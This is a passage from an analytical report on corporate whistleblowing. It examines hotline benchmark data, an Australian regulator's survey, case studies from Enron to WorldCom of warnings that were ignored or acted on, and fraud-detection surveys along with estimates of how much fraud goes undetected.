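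The figure is compatible with both. Suppose 1,000 employees report misconduct internally, 30 of them later go to a regulator, and 10 other employees go straight to the regulator. Then 75% of the regulator's 40 informants reported internally first, whether the companies fixed the other 970 problems or ignored them all. Judging internal channels requires knowing how many internal reports ended the misconduct.

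The fact that someone didn't go outside the organisation is poor evidence that they were satisfied with the response to their internal report, so the Australian finding that 90% of whistleblowing stays inside does little to support the companies. Among the British callers whose notes recorded a result, 84% said after their first attempt that nothing had been done or that they had little faith in the investigation. Even so, at least 71% of the 868 callers had not gone to an outsider by the end of the notes.

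The critics' evidence, by contrast, overrepresents cases in which internal reporting failed. It comes from advice lines, SEC awards and lists of famous whistleblowers, such as the one Beri and Baker sampled, so it can't show how common failure is. A survey of Norwegian public employees comes closer to a fair sample. Vandekerckhove and Phillips report that 36% of its whistleblowers had to raise the matter again because their first report brought no improvement or explanation. Some of the other 64% may have got a result, and others may have given up.

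To find out which reading is right, researchers would have to track everyone who tells anybody inside the organization, including those who only mention it to a supervisor in casual conversation, and learn what had happened a year later. Large employee surveys could do much of this by asking people who reported misconduct three more questions: whom they told first, whether the misconduct stopped, and, if they told nobody else, why not. The companies' reading would be right if most of those who stopped after one report said the problem had been fixed, and the critics' would be right if most said that trying again was pointless or dangerous. Because companies seldom tell employees what came of their reports, someone independent would also need to check a sample of the answers against what the company had done.

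## What hotlines receive and what becomes of the reports

Unlike employee surveys, companies' own case records show what the company did with each report. In the largest collection of these records, a typical organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. About half of the reports concerned how people treat one another at work, and about 4% concerned accounting. The organization closed a typical case in four weeks and judged 44% of the allegations to be at least partly true.

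These figures come from NAVEX's 2026 benchmark, which draws on NAVEX's customers. Each organization judges the reports it receives, even though they concern its own staff and sometimes its senior managers. NAVEX calculates most measures for each organization and then takes the median, so a retailer with 200,000 employees counts the same as a manufacturer with 2,000.

| Measure | How NAVEX calculates it | Median organization, 2025 |
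|---|---|---|
| Report volume | Reports through every channel the organization records, per 100 employees | 1.65 |
| Anonymity | Share of reports whose author gave no name | 55% |
| Follow-up | Share of anonymous reports whose author returned to the system at least once | 31% |
| Substantiation rate | Allegations found wholly or partly correct, as a share of those found either correct or incorrect | 44% |
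| Closure time | Calendar days from receiving a report to closing the case | 28 |
| Reporting delay | Days from the alleged incident to the report | 8 |

### The organizations that drop out

Report volume varies widely across organizations. The middle half received between 0.71 and 4.36 reports per 100 employees, and a tenth received more than 13.6. The pooled figure of 3.1 is higher than the median because organizations with many reports raise it.

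The median is probably too high as a guide to hotlines in general, because NAVEX includes only organizations that received at least 10 reports in the year, which leaves out hotlines that nobody uses. At the median rate of 1.65 reports per 100 employees, an organization needs about 606 employees to receive 10 reports. A company with 200 employees is included only if it receives at least 5 reports per 100 employees, about three times the median. This probably explains much of why organizations with fewer than 2,500 employees have a median of 3.27, while the median is below 1.4 in every larger size group.

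### Mostly complaints about treatment at work

In the median organization, 52.9% of reports are about workplace conduct, which includes rudeness, harassment, discrimination and pay disputes, according to NAVEX's *2026 Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026). Another 20.3% are about business integrity, which includes conflicts of interest, data privacy and bribery. Environment, health and safety make up 6.4%, accounting and auditing 4.3%, and misuse of company assets 4.0%. Another 12.7% fit none of these categories.

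Reports about fraud are therefore rare at any one company. Accounting reports make up 2.3% of all reports in the database, or about 54,000, which works out to one a year for every 1,400 employees. By the same calculation, there is one bribery report a year for every 7,200 employees and one health and safety report a year for every 490. A company with 1,000 employees would go almost a year and a half, on average, between accounting reports.

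Accounting reports make up a much larger share of the total at organizations that receive few reports. A company can therefore receive many more reports by attracting workplace complaints, without receiving any more about fraud. Those complaints may be useful, but a board that wants to know whether employees would report false accounts needs to look at accounting reports separately.

Financial misconduct can be common even when hotline reports about it are rare. In *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct*, Soltes (2018) examined confidential records from several large multinational firms and found that, on average, each firm's own investigators substantiated more than two cases of financial misconduct a week.

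### Reports without a name

The 55% anonymity rate is close to the 56% that Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, gives for its clients. Compliance staff often treat a falling rate as a sign of growing trust, but the rate also depends on which reports a company records. In the median organization in NAVEX's data, 71% of web reports and 50% of phone reports are anonymous, compared with 3% of those that arrive in other ways, mostly in person. A company that starts logging conversations with managers will therefore lower its anonymity rate even if employees' trust has not grown.

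Most anonymous reporters never return to follow up on their reports. The share who do rose from 26% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, but it was 36% in 2019. If 55 of every 100 reports are anonymous and 31% of the people who file them return, about 38 of the 100 come from people whom investigators cannot ask for missing details, such as which invoices a report refers to.

This may be one reason why organizations substantiate 34% of anonymous allegations and 50% of named ones. People with weaker evidence may also prefer to stay anonymous, and investigators may take an unsigned report less seriously. Even at the lower rate, a company that refused anonymous reports would lose a lot of accurate information. At these rates, a typical 100 reports include about 19 substantiated anonymous reports and 23 substantiated named ones. Some of the 19 anonymous reporters would have given their names if required, but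 probably not all of them.

### What a substantiation rate measures

The substantiation rate leaves out cases that the organization closed for insufficient information. Suppose a company closes 100 allegations, finds 33 at least partly correct and 42 incorrect, and has too little information to judge the other 25. Its substantiation rate is 33 ÷ 75, or 44%, although it confirmed only a third of the allegations. Anonymous reports are probably more likely to be closed for insufficient information, so the true gap between anonymous and named reports may be wider than 16 points.

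A low rate can mean that many reports are false, that investigations are weak, or both. If investigators never confirm a false report, then

substantiation rate = share of reports that are true × share of true reports that investigators confirm

A substantiation rate of 44% could come from a company where 44% of reports are true and investigators confirm all of them, or from one where 88% are true and investigators confirm half. The first company has a problem with the quality of its reports, while the second fails to confirm half of the misconduct its employees report. NAVEX asks whether the unsubstantiated reports lack clarity or the investigations miss the issue, but its data can't show which. Someone independent would have to reinvestigate a sample of those reports to find out.

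A high rate isn't always good news either. A company can raise it by screening out difficult cases before anyone investigates, or by telling employees to report only when they have proof. The second approach would discourage a clerk who has seen a suspicious invoice but can't yet prove it is false. A company that wants early warnings has to accept that some will be mistaken.

Substantiation rates differ so much between organizations that companies are probably not all measuring the same thing. A tenth of organizations substantiate 8% or less of allegations, and a tenth substantiate at least 83%. Nestlé substantiated 20% of the 3,218 reports its hotline handled in 2024, according to The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025). That is less than half of NAVEX's median, but the difference doesn't by itself show that Nestlé's employees are less accurate or its investigators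 less able.

Organizations substantiate a median of 33% of phone reports, 39% of web reports and 60% of reports that arrive in other ways. The overall 44% therefore overstates how often they substantiate reports that come through the hotline itself. The rate for other channels may be higher because managers and human resources staff enter a concern in the system only after they have some reason to believe it.

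The type of allegation makes a larger difference. Across all organizations, investigators substantiated 74% of allegations about misuse of assets and 64% about health and safety, but 40% about bribery and 32% about discrimination. A missing laptop or a broken guardrail is easier to verify than a manager's motive. The rate for accounting allegations rose from 48% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, then fell to 46% in 2025. Employees' ability to spot false accounts is unlikely to have changed that much in two years, so the swing more likely reflects changes in the mix of cases or in how companies classify them.

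### Complaints of retaliation

Organizations substantiated 16% of retaliation complaints in 2025, the lowest rate for any of NAVEX's 24 types of report and two percentage points lower than in 2024. An employee who complains of retaliation has to show that something bad happened and that the report caused it. A manager can usually offer another explanation for a poor review or a lost promotion. The company also has a reason not to investigate thoroughly, since a finding of retaliation could help the employee in a lawsuit.

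The rate also seems to depend on where the organization is based. In the NAVEX article *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*, Loveday reports that in 2024 organizations based in Europe substantiated 32% of these complaints and those based in North America 17%. Loveday suggests that companies investigate with different rigor and that attitudes to retaliation differ. Differences in employment law could also contribute. A higher rate of false complaints in North America seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

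Retaliation is the main issue in only 1.2% of reports in NAVEX's data, whereas 46% of those who reported misconduct in the two large employee surveys said they experienced it. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the surveys also count snubs as retaliation and include people who reported to supervisors, while NAVEX counts only the main issue in each report. But an employee who has been punished for reporting has little reason to trust the same company with a second report, so a company with few retaliation complaints may still have a lot of retaliation.

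### Closing a case

The median time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. NAVEX suggests heavier workloads, more complex cases and extra checks on the output of AI tools as possible reasons. Part of the increase may only reflect a change in how organizations record cases. In 2024, they closed 25% to 37% of cases within 24 hours, depending on the category, compared with 15% to 25% in 2025. NAVEX warns that many of these cases aren't resolved, because staff mark a case as closed when they refer it to another department. If staff did this less often in 2025, the median would rise even if investigators worked as quickly as before.

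More difficult allegations take longer to close. The median is 16 days for an imminent threat to people or property, 40 for accounting and 68 for bribery. Employees also wait longer to report accounting problems, a median of 15 days compared with 5 for environment, health and safety. Adding the two accounting medians gives roughly eight weeks from incident to closure.

When organizations do substantiate a report, they usually act. They took no action in 13.7% of substantiated cases in 2025, the lowest share in five years, and disciplined somebody in about a third. Of the accounting cases, 28.8% ended with somebody leaving the organization. At Nestlé, 119 people left their jobs as a result of roughly 640 substantiated reports. Organizations with fewer than 2,500 employees took no action in 35.9% of cases, far more often than larger ones did. There may sometimes be a good reason for not acting,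 for instance if the person responsible has already left.

None of these outcomes shows whether the misconduct stopped. Training, for example, counts as an outcome whether or not anybody behaves differently afterward.

### A regulator's survey of Australian companies

Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2025), set quotas for industry, size and type of company and chose companies mostly at random to fill them, so its sample doesn't depend on who buys a particular product. In September 2025, 134 companies answered its 47 questions about their whistleblower programs and the 8,095 reports they had received in the year to June. ASIC accepted approximate figures and didn't verify the answers. Half of the companies included employees outside Australia.

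The median company received 0.22 reports per 100 employees, far below NAVEX's median. ASIC compares its result with NAVEX's 2024 median of 2.21, which covers only organizations that record reports from all sources. The 2024 median was 1.04 for organizations that record only phone and web reports, which is closer to what ASIC asked about. North American organizations dominate NAVEX's data, and volumes are lower elsewhere. The 2025 median was 0.83 for organizations based in Asia Pacific and 0.77 for those based in Europe. NAVEX's 10-report minimum also accounts for some of the gap, because a company at the Australian median would need about 4,500 employees to qualify for the database.

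ASIC's survey includes the unused hotlines that NAVEX leaves out. Thirty companies, or 22%, had received no reports. Most were small, but six had more than 2,500 employees. At the median rate, a company with 2,500 employees would receive five or six reports a year on average. If reports arrived independently of one another, it would have a year with none only about once in 250 years. Those six companies therefore probably differ from the rest in some way, but the reason for a low volume can be good or bad.

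Companies told ASIC that an average of 39% of reports qualified for protection under Australia's whistleblower law, and that they substantiated an average of 24% of those. The 24% isn't comparable with NAVEX's 44%, because it covers only legally protected reports and the companies may have treated inconclusive cases differently. Among the companies with at least five protected reports, nine substantiated 10% or less of them and another nine substantiated more than 40%.

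The substantiation rate also varied with who investigated, averaging 39% where the legal department usually did so and 26% where human resources did. Lawyers may investigate more thoroughly, or they may receive cases with better evidence. Companies that sent some investigations to outsiders substantiated about as many reports as other companies of similar size, but took 62 days on average rather than 40. This is only weak evidence that outside investigators don't find more, because companies may send them the hardest cases.

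Investigations took 49 days on average. The companies that finished in under three weeks substantiated 15% of protected reports, while slower groups averaged between 26% and 33%. Quick investigators may be missing things, or they may have received many reports that were easy to dismiss. Only four companies were in the fastest group, so the difference could also be chance. The difference is still a reason not to treat a short closure time as a sign of quality.

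Many companies lacked practices that ASIC recommends. A quarter gave staff no regular training on the program, 30% didn't review whether it was effective, and 14% had nobody responsible for protecting whistleblowers from harm. Companies with more of the recommended practices generally received more reports. Among those with at least 5,000 employees, the median was 0.45 reports per 100 employees with regular training and 0.05 with none. ASIC infers from this that well-informed employees are more likely to speak up. That may be right, but a company that already receives many reports also has more reason to invest in training. The pattern also doesn't hold across industries. Manufacturers had the third-highest average score for good practice but a median of only 0.05 reports, while retailers scored third-lowest and had a median of 0.31.

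The most common gap was employee feedback. In the previous year, 58% of companies had not asked staff for feedback on the program or on whether they felt able to speak up. This feedback is particularly important for companies that receive few reports, because it can reach employees who saw misconduct and stayed silent. ASIC plans to contact the companies with the weakest practices.

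## Companies that ignored or punished internal warnings

In each of the six cases below, a warning reached senior people, who ignored it, acted on it too slowly or targeted the person who made it. At Wells Fargo, some of the warnings came through a hotline. In the other cases, people mostly wrote letters and emails or spoke to someone they hoped would help. The cases therefore offer more evidence about how companies respond to warnings than about how to collect them.

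### Enron

In August 2001, Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the Houston energy trader Enron, wrote to its chairman and chief executive, Kenneth Lay. In the seven-page unsigned letter, she said she was "incredibly nervous" that accounting scandals would bring the company down (PBS, 2002). She questioned how Enron accounted for and disclosed certain deals, particularly those with a related partnership called LJM, according to *Preliminary Investigation of Allegations of an Anonymous Employee* (2001) by Enron's law firm, Vinson & Elkins. She soon gave her name and spent about an hour explaining her concerns to Lay. She later recalled that he was somewhat skeptical because Enron's own lawyers and accountants, its auditor Arthur Andersen and Vinson & Elkins had all vetted the deals (Los Angeles Times, 2006).

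Lay ordered an investigation and gave it to Vinson & Elkins, with help from Andersen, so the investigators were checking transactions their own firms had already vetted. They called the deals "creative and aggressive" but saw no reason to think them technically improper, CNN/Money (2002) reports. According to Graczyk's *Outside law firm probed complaints*, a partner at the law firm later testified that office gossip and footnotes in financial reports had fueled many of Watkins's concerns. He also said the firm had found no evidence of retaliation against her.

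Watkins met Lay twice more in late October and urged him to restate the company's income. Enron went bankrupt less than four months after her letter. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in February 2002, a speaker said that a report by Enron's directors had just confirmed her analysis of some of the LJM deals, and that nobody at Enron or Andersen had tried to address her concerns before then. The reporting process failed at the investigation stage because the investigation wasn't independent.

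### Wells Fargo

Under pressure to meet sales targets, staff at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' authorization, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank had early signs of the problem, since a board committee had received quarterly reports covering sales misconduct and related calls to the ethics line from at least 2002, according to the board's investigation (Fortune, 2017).

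The bank responded mainly by firing employees who had broken the rules. It dismissed about 5,300 people between January 2011 and March 2016 for sales violations, not for calling the ethics line. The directors who investigated concluded that managers had blamed individuals without asking why so many had broken the rules, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings*. They also accused the head of retail banking, Carrie Tolstedt, of obstructing the board's efforts to understand the problem, Financial Advisor reports. In 2015, executives left members of the board's risk committee with the impression that the bank had fired only 230 people for sales abuses, according to Financial Planning's *Wells Fargo board claws back $28M more from ex-CEO*. The directors said they learned the larger figure only in September 2016, when the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with regulators.

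These findings come from directors who had an interest in blaming executives, and Fortune's commentary argues that the quarterly reports had given the board fair warning. On either account, the process failed at the last step, when the bank acted on individual violations but left in place the sales targets that were causing them.

### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Howard Wilkinson ran the Baltic trading business of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, from Tallinn. He became suspicious of a London business that moved more than $1 million through the bank's Estonian branch almost daily, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How One Stubborn Banker Exposed a $200 Billion Russian Money-Laundering Scandal* (2018). On December 27, 2013, he sent head office in Copenhagen a report about a British-registered customer that had filed false accounts. Berlingske, the Danish newspaper that investigated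 the affair, reported that he sent it to the bank's head of credit and risk, its head of Baltic activities, the executives responsible for preventing money laundering, and internal audit. Wilkinson filed four reports in all, according to City AM's *Danske Bank's British money laundering whistleblower reveals himself*.

Internal auditors and the Estonian regulator both found serious weaknesses in the branch's controls in 2014. But ACAMS reports that Danske did not finish dropping its riskiest foreign customers until April 2016. That was about 28 months after Wilkinson's first report. Wilkinson had left in April 2014, and his lawyer says the bank made him sign a restrictive non-disclosure agreement, according to the Whistleblowers Blog.

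In 2018 it became public that some €200 billion had passed through the branch in eight years, much of it suspicious by the bank's own account, according to OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists. The chief executive resigned, and Danske Bank now accepts that it reacted "too late and too slowly." The warning had reached people outside the branch and auditors had confirmed the weaknesses, so here too the failure was in not acting on the warning soon enough.

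### Barclays

In June 2016 the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter about its appointment of Tim Main to a senior post in New York. Main was a friend and former colleague of the chief executive, Jes Staley, and some of the allegations concerned Staley himself. Staley considered the letter an unfair attack on Main and tried to identify the writer. The bank sought help from the US Postal Service, according to Personnel Today. Staley said he was protecting a colleague who had been through personal difficulties, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA fines Barclays CEO £642,430 over whistleblowing conduct*.

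Two UK regulators fined Staley a combined £642,430 in May 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2018) sets its share at £321,230, after a 30% discount for settling early. The Associated Press' *UK Authority Fines Barclays CEO in Whistleblower Affair* reports that the other regulator said his conflict of interest should have kept him away from the matter. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000 and had to report to the regulators each year until the end of 2020 on whistleblowing cases against its senior managers and any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The Bank of England calls these reporting requirements the first of their kind.

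The fines were for trying to identify the letter's writer, so they don't establish that its allegations were true. They show that anonymity is weaker protection when the person a letter criticizes can use company resources to find its writer. The third link in the chain, the response, failed because no one independent controlled it.

### Wirecard

Employees of Wirecard, a German payments company, took their suspicions to Pav Gill, its in-house lawyer in Singapore, according to Fraud Conference News' *What We Can Learn From the Wirecard Whistleblower* (2021). Gill began an internal investigation, and the deputy general counsel responsible for compliance authorized him to copy a suspect's mailbox. The company also hired an outside law firm. The investigators soon found that staff had emailed themselves other companies' logos and faked contracts and invoices, the NZ Herald reports. Senior management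 took no action against the suspects. Instead, Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, who was also responsible for the Asian business, took control of the investigation.

Wirecard had forced Gill out by October 2018. His mother contacted the Financial Times, according to McCrum, Palma and Storbeck's *A mother-son combo that exposed German company accounting scandal* (2021). After the newspaper published the allegations, Wirecard said that its compliance team had found no evidence for them and that they might stem from personal animosity between employees, according to FinTech Futures' *Wirecard reveals investigation into accounting allegations*. The company collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that it had misrepresented its funds by €1.9 billion.

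Gill is the source for much of this story, and he now runs a business that sells reporting software, according to Finextra. But Wirecard's collapse makes its denial much harder to believe than his account. The reporting process failed during the investigation, which was producing evidence of forgery until an executive with a stake in the result took it over.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to replace ordinary blood draws with a few drops from a fingertip. The company was private, its staff believed they were transforming medicine, and Holmes controlled the board. In 2013 it began testing patients' blood through Walgreens pharmacies. The company's president, Ramesh Balwani, oversaw the lab that tested the samples, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), which upheld his and Holmes's fraud convictions. He and Holmes were a couple until 2016.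 An employee worried about the lab would therefore be complaining about Balwani's work, and anyone who went over his head would reach Holmes.

Erika Cheung, a junior lab worker, testified that the Edison, the company's own testing device, kept failing quality-control tests for vitamin D. Under the lab's rules, she could not use it on patient samples after these failures. Her concerns reached both executives by email. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial* reports that Balwani called the performance unacceptable, while Holmes asked whether a traditional machine could run the sample and how fast they could fix the problem. But Cheung said that an employee then left out some of the data so that the device appeared to pass, and that the lab ran a patient's sample on it anyway. She said the lab frequently discarded data this way.

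When Cheung took her concerns to Balwani, he asked what made her think she was qualified to judge. He also told her to process samples "without question" if she wanted to keep working there, MassDevice reports.

In April 2014, her colleague Tyler Shultz emailed Holmes five dense paragraphs about the lab's testing practices, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). His grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the board, which gave Tyler a way to raise concerns that few junior employees have. Cheung and Tyler had dinner at George's home and told him that the company's claims didn't match what was happening inside. George didn't believe his grandson. Holmes had assured George that Theranos went beyond all regulatory standards, Tyler said in an interview that Michigan Public (2022) published.

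The warnings to Balwani and Holmes at Theranos failed because neither was independent. George Shultz was outside management, but he relied on Holmes, the chief executive, to tell him whether the complaint about her company was true. Even without understanding blood testing, he could have asked for someone outside the company to compare the lab's quality-control records with what it was telling patients.

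Secrecy made the warnings easier to dismiss. In an email exchange, Doyle and Holmes's *trade secret policy* (2012), Holmes asked for extra confidentiality procedures "even inside a given team." A later exchange, Young (2014), instructs that staff who had validated a test method sign a trade-secret document. When employees know only their own part of the work, others can object that they have missed the rest. Holmes's lawyer made this objection at trial, suggesting that Cheung had seen a small portion of the operations and that Holmes and others were trying to fix the errors, according to Courthouse News. A junior employee can mistake a temporary fault for a permanent one, which was a reason to have someone independent check Cheung's claims. Instead, Balwani used her lack of standing to justify sending her back to work.

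Better credentials might not have helped. Adam Rosendorff, a director of the lab, also emailed Holmes about the device's effectiveness. Courthouse News reports that she encouraged him not to do anything he wasn't completely confident in. That answer seemed reasonable too, but the appeal judges describe employees raising concerns as problems arose, and two executives dismissing those concerns or blaming something other than the device.

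Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff all became sources for John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal, who said he could not have broken the story without them. News reports exposed the lab's problems in late 2015, about a year and a half after Shultz's email. Around the same time, federal inspectors arrived unannounced and concluded that the lab's deficiencies put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy." At the trials, one patient described a false positive HIV test, and another described an incorrect result about her pregnancy. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud, although Holmes's jury acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. Holmes was sentenced to 135 months and Balwani to 155, according to Piedmont Exedra's *'Half-truths and outright lies'*.

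### Who controlled the response

| Company | Who received the warning | Who controlled the response | Link that broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Chairman and chief executive | The chairman, using the law firm and auditor that had vetted the deals | Investigated |
| Wells Fargo | Ethics line, then a board committee | Executives, including the head of the division at fault | Acted on |
| Danske Bank | Head-office executives, internal audit and the head of Baltic activities | Head-office executives | Acted on |
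| Barclays | The bank, then its chief executive | The chief executive, whom the letter criticized | Reaches someone independent |
| Wirecard | In-house lawyers | The executive responsible for the business under investigation | Investigated |
| Theranos | Both top executives and a director | The same two executives | Reaches someone independent |

In all six companies the warning got through, and in five of them the people it threatened largely controlled the response. Danske, the sixth, fits this pattern less well. Its executives responsible for preventing money laundering had reason to play down a report that their procedures had failed, but internal audit also received the report and found serious problems. Danske's delay may owe as much to ordinary reluctance to close a business as to self-protection.

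Publicizing a hotline more widely or simplifying its form would have done little for any of these companies. At Theranos, a hotline that sent reports to management would have sent Cheung's warning to the same two people.

### An internal warning that worked at WorldCom

WorldCom, a US telecommunications company, made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002, under the direction of its chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found that many finance employees knew or suspected that the accounts were wrong. Few objected, because they believed they would lose their jobs if they did. The investigators learned of only two complaints about accounting to human resources. The company acted on neither, and both employees left soon afterward. The investigators had joined the board after the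 fraud came to light, so they had no past decisions of their own to defend, but they could not interview Sullivan or several other central figures.

WorldCom's internal auditors found the fraud. In May 2002 their head, Cynthia Cooper, started a review of capital spending earlier than planned. One of her managers gained access to the accounting system and quickly found large, round entries that recorded the everyday cost of carrying calls as investment, which raised reported profit. According to WorldCom's *Revised Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act* (2002), Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked Cooper on June 11 to delay the review. On about June 12 she contacted Max Bobbitt, the independent director who chaired the audit committee.

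Bobbitt and the company's external auditor thought June 14 was too early to tell the full committee, because Cooper was still gathering evidence. On June 17, the controller admitted to Cooper that he had nothing to support the entries. Three days later, Sullivan asked Bobbitt to wait until the end of the week to tell the committee, but Bobbitt refused. The committee met that day, listened to Sullivan and gave him until Monday to justify his accounting. On June 25, 13 days after Cooper's call, the board fired Sullivan and informed the SEC.

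Cooper's case differed from the six failures in several ways. She took her evidence from the company's ledger, so she didn't depend on explanations from the people she suspected. A year earlier, the controller had kept her team out of the relevant part of the system. She could also call a director, who could consult an auditor with no earlier opinion to defend, because KPMG had replaced Andersen in May. At Enron, Andersen helped review deals it had already vetted. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive who had dominated WorldCom's board, had resigned in April. One case can't show which of these differences mattered most.

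The audit committee's diligence probably wasn't the reason. Before 2002 it met for as little as three to five hours a year, and Beresford and colleagues thought its members didn't understand the company's finances well enough. The committee still acted within days of hearing the auditors' findings.

Cooper's warning stopped further false accounting but came too late to save WorldCom. The fraud had already run for three years, and the company filed for bankruptcy less than a month after announcing it.

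### What the cases can't show

Most of these cases, like Beri and Baker's famous whistleblowers, are known because internal reporting failed, so they can't show how often it fails. The same bias makes the pattern in the table weaker evidence. If the accused control the response to 80% of warnings about senior executives, about five in six scandals will involve such control even if it makes no difference to the outcome. Watkins's letter looks unmistakable in hindsight, but two professional firms had told Lay that the deals were sound.

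Comparisons within a single company are more informative because much else stays the same. At Wirecard, the investigation found forged documents while the legal department ran it, then stalled after Marsalek took over. At WorldCom, complaints to human resources about accounting led to no action, while the auditors' evidence led to Sullivan's dismissal once it reached an independent director. The auditors also had stronger proof than most employees could have gathered, which may partly explain the different outcome. These cases still suggest that control of the response matters, but they can't show how often companies get this wrong.

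## Why fraud surveys rank tips first, and what that ranking shows

Advocates of hotlines usually rely more on a ranking of fraud detection methods, based on thousands of cases, than on individual cases. In all 14 editions of its fraud report since 1996, ACFE has found that tips uncover more frauds than any other method. In the 2026 edition, tips uncovered 43% of frauds, and internal audit came second with 15%. The ranking covers only certain frauds, and many of the tips it counts did not come through a hotline, but people usually conclude from it that hotlines are important, as CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* does.

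### How the survey collects its cases

ACFE ran the survey online from July to September 2025 and opened it to Certified Fraud Examiners, who hold its professional qualification. It asked each examiner to describe the largest occupational fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. An occupational fraud is one that people commit against the organization they work for. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of the 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. Most respondents investigated fraud for their own employer, while 22% worked for professional services firms and 17% for law enforcement.

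Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, while 14% were anonymous. (Some tips had more than one source.) Since 43% of cases began with a tip, about 24% began with a tip from a known employee (43% × 55%). If every anonymous tip also came from an employee, the share would be about 30%.

Tips uncovered frauds no sooner than internal audit or management review did, typically after 12 months. Surveillance and monitoring caught few frauds, but caught those after a median of six months.

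### Which frauds and tips get counted

The survey can include a fraud only if it reached an examiner. If an accountant finds a discrepancy while reconciling the accounts, and the thief confesses and leaves that afternoon, the company may never call an examiner. A tip is only an allegation, so somebody usually has to investigate it before the company can act. The examiner must also have identified the perpetrator, which probably favors tips as well, because tips often name a suspect, unlike a gap in the inventory. But 22% of respondents were internal auditors, who presumably see many of the frauds that internal audit uncovers, so the net effect on the ranking is unknown.

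The data also leave out tips that led nowhere, whether they were false or the company ignored them, so the 43% is not the share of tips that uncovered fraud. It would be the same whether companies received two tips or two hundred for every fraud they uncovered.

Asking respondents for their largest case also changes the mix of detection methods. Each respondent described only one case. About 41% had investigated five or fewer in the past two years, but about 29% had investigated more than 20, so they each left out at least 20 smaller ones. Frauds detected through the police or external auditors had much higher median losses than those detected through tips, so asking for the largest case probably inflates the shares of those two methods. It could raise or lower the share for tips.

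Some employees reported their tip to a supervisor rather than a hotline, so the share of cases that began with an employee's hotline report must be lower than the 24% to 30% above, perhaps much lower.

Whether the ranking applies elsewhere depends most on the kind of wrongdoing. Ninety percent of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, 45% involved corruption such as bribery and kickbacks, and 6% involved false financial statements. Some cases fell into more than one category. In most of these cases the company was the victim, so its leaders had good reason to want the information. At Enron and Theranos, by contrast, a report threatened the people who received it.

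Even among the survey's cases, frauds by owners or executives lasted longer, a median of 23 months compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. Organizations gave no punishment to 12% of the owners and executives, compared with 2% of the employees, though some owners may have had nobody above them to punish them.

Tips rank lower in a survey with a different design. PwC's *Global Economic Crime Survey 2022* (2022) asked UK companies how they had first detected their most serious fraud. Routine internal audit and monitoring for suspicious activity ranked joint first, whistleblowing hotlines joint eighth, and tip-offs joint tenth. The survey included fraud by outsiders such as hackers, whom employees are unlikely to know anything about. It also listed hotlines and tip-offs separately, which lowers the rank of each.

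### How many frauds never come to light

The 43% is a share of discovered frauds. Calculating the share of all frauds that tips uncover requires an estimate of how many stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this number for large US listed companies by studying what happened after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all clients of Enron's auditor, Andersen, came under suspicion and soon had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) all had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that it had not. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003,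 so the new scrutiny could expose these frauds but could not have deterred anyone from starting them.

The method relies on two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it. If both are true, the rate of exposed fraud among former Andersen clients is the real rate of fraud at both groups of companies. It follows that

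share of fraud detected in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

If 1% of other companies and 3% of former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, for example, the share would be one-third. The actual share depended on the measure of fraud. It was 29% for frauds that auditors helped to expose, 34% for corrections of past accounts that went beyond clerical errors, 47% for shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud and 52% for SEC enforcement actions. The researchers' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It combines the first two measures, because new auditors were most likely to find all the cases in those categories. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), an earlier draft, put the share at one-quarter.

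The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. Between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than other companies on any of eight measures. Between 2004 and 2006, when the special scrutiny had presumably faded, the amount of fraud detected again did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, which would make 33% too high. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud at former Andersen clients, the share detected in normal times would be about 26%. But a different error could make the estimate too low. New auditors worried about their own reputations may have demanded corrections that other auditors would have considered unnecessary, in which case some of the apparent fraud was a disagreement about accounting. The researchers also stress that they measured alleged fraud, because companies usually settle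 these cases before a court rules on intent.

Most of the examiners' cases were thefts from employers rather than false statements by large listed companies, and nobody knows whether thefts are detected at the same rate. The table therefore only illustrates how much the undetected cases could matter. It applies the survey's percentages to 100 frauds, using the best estimate and both ends of the confidence interval.

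| Of every 100 frauds | If 24% come to light | If 33% come to light | If 45% come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tip uncovers | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| Internal audit uncovers | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Another method uncovers | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| Nobody uncovers | 76 | 67 | 55 |

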